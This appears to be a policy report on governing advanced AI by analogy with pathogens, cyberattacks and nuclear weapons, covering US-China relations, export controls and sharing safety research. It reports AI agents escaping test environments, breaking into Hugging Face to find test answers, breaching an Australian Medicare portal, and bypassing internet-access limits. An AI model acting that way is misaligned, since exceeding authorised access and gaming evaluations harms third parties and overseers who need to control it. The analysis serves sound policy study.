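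The United States and China have done no joint research on AI safety and have agreed on no binding limits. On steps 1 to 3, their written promises to each other are mostly more specific than the summit texts, probably because two governments can settle narrow points that would be dropped in talks among 60. But bilateral promises depend more on the people who made them, and these promises rest largely on the personal relations between two presidents, one of whom must leave office in January 2029.

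## How AI risks resemble and differ from pathogens and cyberattacks

Past cooperation on biosecurity and cybersecurity is a guide to cooperation on AI only where AI risks resemble pathogens or cyberattacks. The table compares the three fields on seven features that make cooperation easier or harder. Some AI entries are split between misuse and loss of control, which often differ on these features.

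| Feature | Pathogens | Cyberattacks | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the dangerous thing? | Nature, many laboratories and perhaps a few states | Many states and criminal groups | A few companies at the frontier, and anyone with suitable hardware once the weights are public |
| Does it spread by itself? | Yes, if contagious | Worms do, most intrusions don't | No known case outside tests, but the ability is growing |
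| Can others identify its source? | Sometimes, after months or years | Often, but slowly and with disputed proof | For an escaped agent, often only with the developer's help |
| How fast does harm follow? | Days to weeks | Seconds to years | Hours to days for an agent online, weeks for an AI-aided pathogen |
| Can defence keep up? | Well against known diseases, late against new ones | Partly | Uncertain |
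| Do states want it as a weapon? | None openly | Yes, many | Yes, but none wants to lose control of it |
| How far do private firms control it? | Little | They own most networks, but not most attackers' tools | Almost completely at the frontier |

### Who holds it and who wants it

New pathogens can come from nature, and laboratories in many countries keep dangerous samples. Spies and criminals hide their hacking tools. Frontier models, by contrast, belong to a few well-known companies, so governments should find them easier to control than pathogens or malware.

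This advantage may not last long for any particular model, because comparable open-weight models tend to follow within about a year. Unlike a laboratory, which can destroy its last sample of a virus, a developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Private control of AI also makes promises between governments less reliable. Governments ran the smallpox campaign and knew roughly what their own health services could do. A government that promises to keep AI under control depends on companies to fulfill that promise, and it may not know what they are currently testing.

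AI misuse is more like cyberattack than disease because states are interested in AI weapons. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, but many employ hackers, and both the United States and China are developing autonomous weapons. Loss of control differs from misuse because no government gains from an AI agent that ignores its own operators. Rivals' shared interest in preventing it is therefore closer to the one they had in ending smallpox. Unlike with smallpox, however, they may disagree about how likely the threat is.

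A contagious virus spreads without help, and the Morris worm spread by itself between computers with certain flaws. A frontier model is a very large file that runs on powerful servers, so it can't run on an ordinary office computer as a worm can. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models are quickly getting better at copying themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This finding comes from tests, and no model is publicly known to have spread by copying itself.

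### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym when some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent.

Hugging Face took three days to notice the agents and many hours to remove them, according to *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast. Its staff then rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. On 16 July the company announced that someone using powerful autonomous AI had attacked it, and it told the police. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about the incident on 21 July.

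For those five days, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not whose system it was. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to guess whose system was responsible.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore know about the earlier weeks mostly from OpenAI's own account.

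The incident is better evidence that harm can spread between companies than between countries, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States.

### The Medicare breach

The breach in Australia did cross a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

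- **18 June (19 June in Australia).** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from one Australian institute. It then breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
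- **10 September.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September.** The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** They confirm that the portal has a flaw.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

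The damage was therefore small, but the delay matters. Australia and the United States are close allies, so distrust between their governments can't explain why Australia waited 12 weeks to hear of the breach. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find and record it and another four to report it. A hotline between the two governments would have helped only if OpenAI had told the US government sooner.

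OpenAI could find the breach months later because it had kept records of what its agents did. Nobody has a comparable record of an outbreak. Moscow took 13 years to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk, and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. An escaped agent may therefore be easier to trace than a virus, if its developer checks its records and reports what it finds. Without that help, the victim faces much the same problem as in an ordinary cyberattack, where investigators may name a culprit who denies responsibility.

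The agents also worked faster than a disease spreads. Covid-19 took about a month to get from a cluster of patients in Wuhan to 18 other countries, while the agents did their damage at Hugging Face in days. A human intruder can be just as quick, or can wait for years, as Volt Typhoon did.

### How much AI helps with biology

AI models score well on written tests of biological knowledge, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill. The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with the practical work comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of recreating a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core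 series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The trial had better safeguards against bias than most research on this subject, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and independent judges decided who had succeeded. The result is some reassurance that a chatbot did not give beginners the skills of a virologist in 2025.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. Each group had about 76 people, so the percentages represent roughly four successes against five. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, from five people to ten, a trial of this size would probably have failed to distinguish that from chance. The participants were also novices, whereas a terrorist group might recruit someone with laboratory training. The models tested are now more than a year old.

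AISI's findings are more worrying. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on research on more than 30 advanced systems, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help.

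Part of the difference is probably that a model can correct a written protocol more easily than it can correct someone's clumsy handling of a cell culture. But this doesn't explain the internal studies, which involved practical work. Hong and colleagues give more detail about their method, so their result deserves more weight for the models they tested. Neither result establishes how much help the models of late 2026 would give.

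Even if AI makes a biological attack more likely, it doesn't make the resulting disease spread faster or vaccines arrive sooner. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public. Existing biosecurity defences still apply to AI-aided attacks, with the same weaknesses.

### How much AI helps with cyberattacks

AISI's evidence on cyberattacks is clearer, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A real company might be harder to attack, since its staff may notice an intruder and shut it out.

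AISI also measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI is unsure whether they mark a new, faster trend.

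The length of tasks that AI models can handle grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a rule that took governments two years to negotiate would apply to models that can handle tasks about 34 times as long as models could when the talks began. That rate may not last two years, but it shows why a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date.

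AI models that help attackers can also find flaws for defenders to repair, so better attackers don't necessarily win. If its developer keeps the first such model private and open-weight models follow 3 to 12 months later, defenders have roughly that long to prepare. A large bank may manage this, but a small hospital running ten-year-old software probably won't. The outcome therefore depends as much on how quickly people install repairs as on how quickly AI finds the flaws. Defence against loss of control is harder to judge because it depends on safeguards inside companies, and OpenAI's safeguards failed several times in one summer.

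### What existing treaties cover

Some misuse of AI is already illegal under biosecurity and cybersecurity treaties. If a terrorist uses an AI model to help produce anthrax, the Biological Weapons Convention still applies, because it requires its parties to prohibit and prevent such production on their territory, whatever tools are used. If a criminal uses an AI agent to hack and rob a bank's customers, the Budapest Convention covers the hacking as it would any other.

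Biological and cyber treaties apply to the person who misuses an AI model, and hardly at all to the company that built it. A model that can provide detailed information about viruses has peaceful uses, so it doesn't violate a ban based on purpose. The Budapest Convention also covers hacking tools, but only those designed or adapted primarily for crime, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot. No biological or cyber treaty requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

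The Medicare portal breach could have happened without anyone violating international cyber rules, because those rules do not cover loss of control over an AI system. The Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime treaty both cover people who break into computers intentionally, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the portal. Under the UN norms, states should not *knowingly* let others use their territory for harmful cyber activity, but the US government can hardly have known about a breach that OpenAI had not yet found.

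Existing biosecurity and cybersecurity arrangements could help after harm has occurred. An emergency response team can disconnect a server whether a person or an AI agent is attacking it, and the International Health Regulations apply to an outbreak whatever its cause. But these arrangements don't require a developer to keep its agents contained, or to warn a foreign government if containment fails.

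### What scholars make of the analogies

Most scholars looking for precedents have turned to other technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them partly because influential people were already citing them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, while supporters of open AI models preferred the early internet as a precedent because of its openness. People tend to pick the precedent that supports what they already want, which is a reason to compare several.

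Vermeer thinks the right governance model depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear governance fits if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical goods that inspectors can monitor. Internet governance, led by private bodies, fits if the dangers are small. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, he considers genetic engineering a more promising model and encryption a cautionary example.

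As of late 2026, frontier models are dangerous and expensive, while open-weight models give many of the same abilities to people who could not have built such models themselves. One set of rules is unlikely to suit both kinds of model.

The encryption case is more relevant to open-weight models. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined foreigners got it anyway. American companies probably lost sales, and the weaker versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Controls on model weights could fail in the same way, because weights are also information that people can copy.

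The early history of genetic engineering is more encouraging. In the early 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the work with restrictions. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes, which violated Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known of his plans and had not stopped him.

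Vermeer attributes the earlier success largely to a small community discussing a narrow safety question. AI involves far more people and money, which makes it more like the later case. He deliberately leaves out biological weapons, so his findings can't show whether a treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention would suit AI.

He wrote in 2024 that warnings of an AI catastrophe were less detailed than warnings about nuclear war, and that an alarming incident might make agreement more likely. The events of 2026 have made loss of control much less speculative, but they have had far less effect than Hiroshima did, presumably because nobody died.

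#### The nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. These works describe clear similarities between AI and nuclear technology, including military and civilian uses, strategic importance and the possible scale of the harm. They also describe many differences: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes faster, and countries don't agree on how dangerous it is.

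Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because theories of deterrence give people terms for describing rivalry between AI powers, failed plans serve as warnings, and ambitious old proposals make new ones easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to one of the studies she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. While China is behind in AI, it could see a freeze on development the same way.

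This is a reasonable defence of using analogies for ideas and warnings, but it gives much less support to the claim that a particular institution would work for AI because it worked for nuclear weapons. Hatz notes that history doesn't show what would have happened under a different policy, and that there has been only one nuclear age to study. Countries have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but nobody can say with confidence how much of that they owe to treaties, deterrence or luck.

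#### Lessons from the UN cyber talks

In Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, a former South Korean delegate to the UN cyber talks recalls that in 2021 and 2022 delegates put more effort into opposing their rivals' proposals than into finding common ground. He suspects that countries will compromise even less on AI, because so many see it as essential to their economic success.

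He contrasts this with a technical group at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which began discussing cybersecurity standards for vehicles in 2018 and approved a regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, although neither belongs to the commission, and the group later extended it to motorcycles and scooters. He concludes that governments should add AI to existing rules for each industry instead of creating one large framework.

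Carmakers had a strong reason to accept the standard because they wanted to sell cars in Europe. The same method could work for AI in vehicles, medical devices or banking. It would work less well for an agent like the one in the Medicare case, which was doing general research for its developer and wasn't a product in any industry. Rules for medical software would not have applied to it merely because it ended up in a health portal.

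### Where each comparison misleads

Comparing AI to pathogens makes agreement on AI look too easy, because governments gave up nothing valuable when they eradicated smallpox. The smallpox virus also changed little during the campaign, so the 1967 vaccine still worked in 1977, but an AI test may become useless within a year.

Comparing AI with cyberattacks can make AI seem safer or harder to govern than it is. Most cyberattacks so far have done damage that people could repair, so governments could get by with weak norms while they learned from their mistakes. They might not get a second chance after losing control of a much more capable AI system. But AI may also be easier to govern than hacking, because there are few frontier developers and they are more visible than most hackers.

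Deterrence also works differently for an escaped AI agent than for state-backed hackers. The threat of American sanctions may have reduced Chinese hacking because officials in Beijing could order people to stop. Nobody can threaten an escaped agent with sanctions, so penalties can only work by making its developer more careful beforehand.

The main problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that AI models can be copied. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, but someone who steals a finished model's weights needs only enough hardware to run it. Controls on physical materials are therefore less effective once a model exists, however well they work during training.

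For loss of control, a laboratory leak may be a better comparison than an epidemic, a hack or a bomb. At Sverdlovsk, as in the Medicare case, people accidentally let something dangerous escape. They were best placed to know what had happened but had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI reported its breach far sooner than Moscow reported the Sverdlovsk leak, but a 12-week delay would still have been too long if the AI agent had done serious harm.

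## What a country can and cannot do alone

How much a country can do alone depends a good deal on whether it has frontier developers to regulate. The US government, acting alone, could have made the Medicare breach less likely, for instance by requiring OpenAI to keep its test agents away from other people's computers. Australia could only have fixed its own portal sooner.

### Domestic safety laws

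The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have had to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. Without a treaty, the EU has therefore imposed on American companies several duties that governments have struggled to write into international texts.

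The Act mostly covers models on the market. It exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and testing before release, so it would probably not have stopped OpenAI's internal agent from breaking into a European health portal. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028.

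California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. Besides reporting incidents, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it evidently didn't prevent that. It mainly makes companies disclose what they do, and it gives officials no power to block a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

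Domestic laws have even less effect on models that people download from abroad. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The EU could try to fine Moonshot, but that wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open models.

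### When a developer stops first

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

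OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

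These pauses show that a company can stop within days, without a treaty or even a law. They are weaker evidence that a company will let itself fall behind for the sake of safety. OpenAI was dealing with failures of its own safeguards, which could have brought lawsuits and regulation. The August pause probably delayed it by only a few weeks. Its rivals kept going, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic had paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer, but it did so after its own models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI's September pause is a better test because it had no end date, but OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

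Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. But if every developer followed the new policy, two equally advanced companies would each keep going because the other hadn't stopped. This is Varian's weakest-link problem again. A national law could solve this among American developers by making them all pause together. They would then have only foreign competitors to worry about, in practice Chinese ones.

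### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To account for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That is a generous test, and the lag is six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher.

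In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a similar comparison for cyberattacks. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, in October 2026.

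Neither the four months nor the four to seven months directly measures the gap between the two countries. Epoch's figure covers open-weight models from any country and leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. AISI tested only hacking, partly on simulated networks that nobody was defending. Both figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, and neither measures how many copies of a model a country can run, how careful its developers are, or how fast China would advance if American companies stopped.

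Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI gives each model a single score by fitting a formula to all the results. In this formula, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability *σ(θ − δ)*, where *σ* is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match.

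Much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek comes from the choice of tests. On a public programming test, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the tasks, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test CAISI kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, and outsiders can't check its private tests. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's.

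### Using the time to prepare

Defenders can use the lag to repair their systems, as the US Treasury and the largest American banks did after Mythos. But they may have less time than the full lag, because repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update. An attacker can have a model compare the old and new code, identify the flaw and write an attack on users who haven't yet received the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Software companies can reduce the danger by delivering updates faster.

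Open models help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against agents from OpenAI, another American company. A critic quoted in the same article responds that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

In biosecurity, a country can stockpile vaccines and require its own companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so a government can justify them even if it doubts that AI helps terrorists much. But a terrorist could order the DNA from a country that doesn't screen, and the resulting disease could still cross the border.

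### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to less powerful chips and required licences for sales to many more countries, to stop resale, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

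The rule of 16 November 2026 reverses that advice for AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and frontier developers train on tens of thousands. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries.
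- Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies that file monthly reports are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with different exemptions.
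- The rule repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. This removes a control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

Washington can adopt the new rule alone, but the rule depends on foreign data centres finding out who owns their customers and on other governments tolerating American rules in their territory. It may also be open to challenge in court, because the Commerce Department had asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

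#### Evidence that the controls work

The most direct evidence is the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers. It reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has missed its November target for its next flagship model, and that the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One source says capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall.

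These are mostly forecasts, and the rule is too new to have had much effect. Part of the existing delay at Z.ai comes instead from safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have added against distillation. The companies are looking for ways around the restrictions. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

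ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, and that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months are close to the seven-month lead that Epoch observed, though ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce.

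Export controls explain only part of the 16-fold advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would probably own far fewer chips even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

#### Evidence against

Chinese models have come close to American ones after four years of controls. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that China's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking while costing 40% less.

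A small difference in scores can represent many months of work, especially on tests that have become too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored above 94% on all three mathematics tests, so there was little room for a gap between them. Kimi K3 did very well in the public ranking but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. China has therefore probably not caught up in the most dangerous abilities, which matter most for safety.

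Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the chip rule and how much to the safeguards against distillation. On present evidence, the controls probably delay Chinese developers by some months. They don't make any Chinese model safer, and a developer that is short of computing power might cut safety tests first.

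### If only one country is careful

Suppose two countries are building advanced AI, and their chances of causing a global disaster over some period, *a* and *b*, are each 10%. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is *1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*, or 19%. If one country acted alone and eliminated its own risk, the chance would fall to 10%.

| What happens | Careful country | Other country | Joint risk |
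|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| One acts alone | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Both act | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| One acts and the other slows down | 2% | 8% | 9.8% |
| One acts and the other speeds up | 2% | 15% | 16.7% |
| One acts and the other speeds up a lot | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| One acts, falls behind and relaxes its rules, and the other speeds up | 6% | 15% | 20.1% |

A country that acts alone removes 7.2 percentage points of risk, nearly half of what the two countries could remove together, so its care helps even if the other doesn't join in. But even if it reduced its own risk to zero, the other country's 10% risk would remain.

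The benefit shrinks if the other country skips its safety tests to take the lead. If the other country's risk rises above about 17.3%, the world is worse off than if nobody had acted. A smaller increase has the same effect if the careful country falls behind and then drops some of its precautions to catch up, as the last row shows.

The example assumes that the two risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if both countries relied on the same flawed safety method. If the careful country published a better method, the other country's risk might also fall.

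China's response to an American slowdown is therefore crucial, and ChinaTalk argues that China would probably slow down too. Chinese developers learn from American models and buy training data more cheaply after American companies have used it. If these advantages are worth about six months of progress, and American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate more safely on its own than many people think. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but, in its view, probably not eliminate it.

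This argument is weaker if the safeguards against distillation work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. A Chinese developer that can no longer copy American models would lose less if American companies stopped improving them. The developer would also start further behind, so the United States would still have time for safety work, but it couldn't count on a pause to slow China down as well.

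### Which risks one country can handle

National action works best against harm that starts and ends inside a country. A government can make hospitals test the AI they use, prosecute people who commit fraud with it, and help banks repair their software, and foreign rules would add little to these measures.

The United States and China can each do more than any treaty about accidents at their own companies. Under national law, a government can send an inspector to a laboratory tomorrow and stop a training run the same day. Neither government has made full use of this advantage, so supervising its own developers properly would remove much of the risk from loss of control, even without an agreement between them. In the invented example, each could reach 2% on its own.

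A government acting alone can do less about misuse of open-weight models, because it can strengthen its defences but can't withdraw the weights. It can do least about an accident in a foreign laboratory, or about a rival that mistakes an accident for an attack.

Countries without frontier developers are in the weakest position, and few of them have a market as large as the EU's to bargain with.

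## Which safety work rivals can share

If American researchers found a reliable way to keep AI agents under control, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it too. Critics of cooperation object that the method might also help China build stronger AI or encourage its generals to rely on AI more. How serious this objection is depends largely on the kind of safety work the two countries share.

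### How safety work can strengthen a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples of safety work that also improves AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They can use this to make the model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack better. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, has led to more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

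Even a method that only made AI safer could increase the total danger if people then used AI more. American officials had a similar worry when they considered helping Pakistan with permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States had shared with the Soviet Union. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them.

Suppose Chinese AI systems have a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and a shared method removes 40% of the danger from each system. The chance falls to about 6%. But if China trusts the safer systems enough to use two-thirds more of them, the chance returns to about 10%. Nobody knows how much more China would use them. The objection that increased use could cancel the benefit also applies to safety methods China develops itself, so anyone who fully accepted it would have to hope that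 Chinese safety researchers fail.

Chinese researchers would probably discover many of the same methods anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a reason to protect unpublished work, but hardly a reason to avoid discussing published research, which Chinese developers can already read.

### What researchers and companies have shared

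American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. These figures can't show who learned more from whom. Collaboration may also have fallen since the US government began restricting chip sales to China in late 2022.

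Companies have also shared their expertise, which has sometimes benefited Chinese competitors. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. His successor, Zhang Ya-Qin, became president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

American developers also benefited from the laboratory. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He published residual networks, which add shortcuts between the layers of a neural network so that developers can train much deeper ones. Developers around the world adopted the method.

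The benefits were more one-sided in semiconductors, which Bucknall and colleagues call a prime example of an industry that joint ventures with American firms helped China build. In 2016, the American chipmaker AMD licensed processor technology to a joint venture with Chinese partners, who were soon selling server chips based on it. The US government put the partners on an export blacklist in 2019, but their engineers kept the knowledge they had gained. Safety research need not transfer nearly as much knowledge as these commercial projects did.

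### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of sharing safety research with a rival:

- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to American power stations, for example, researchers might have to tell a rival how operators protect them.
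- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in shared software.

They then judge how serious these risks are in four areas. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

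| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
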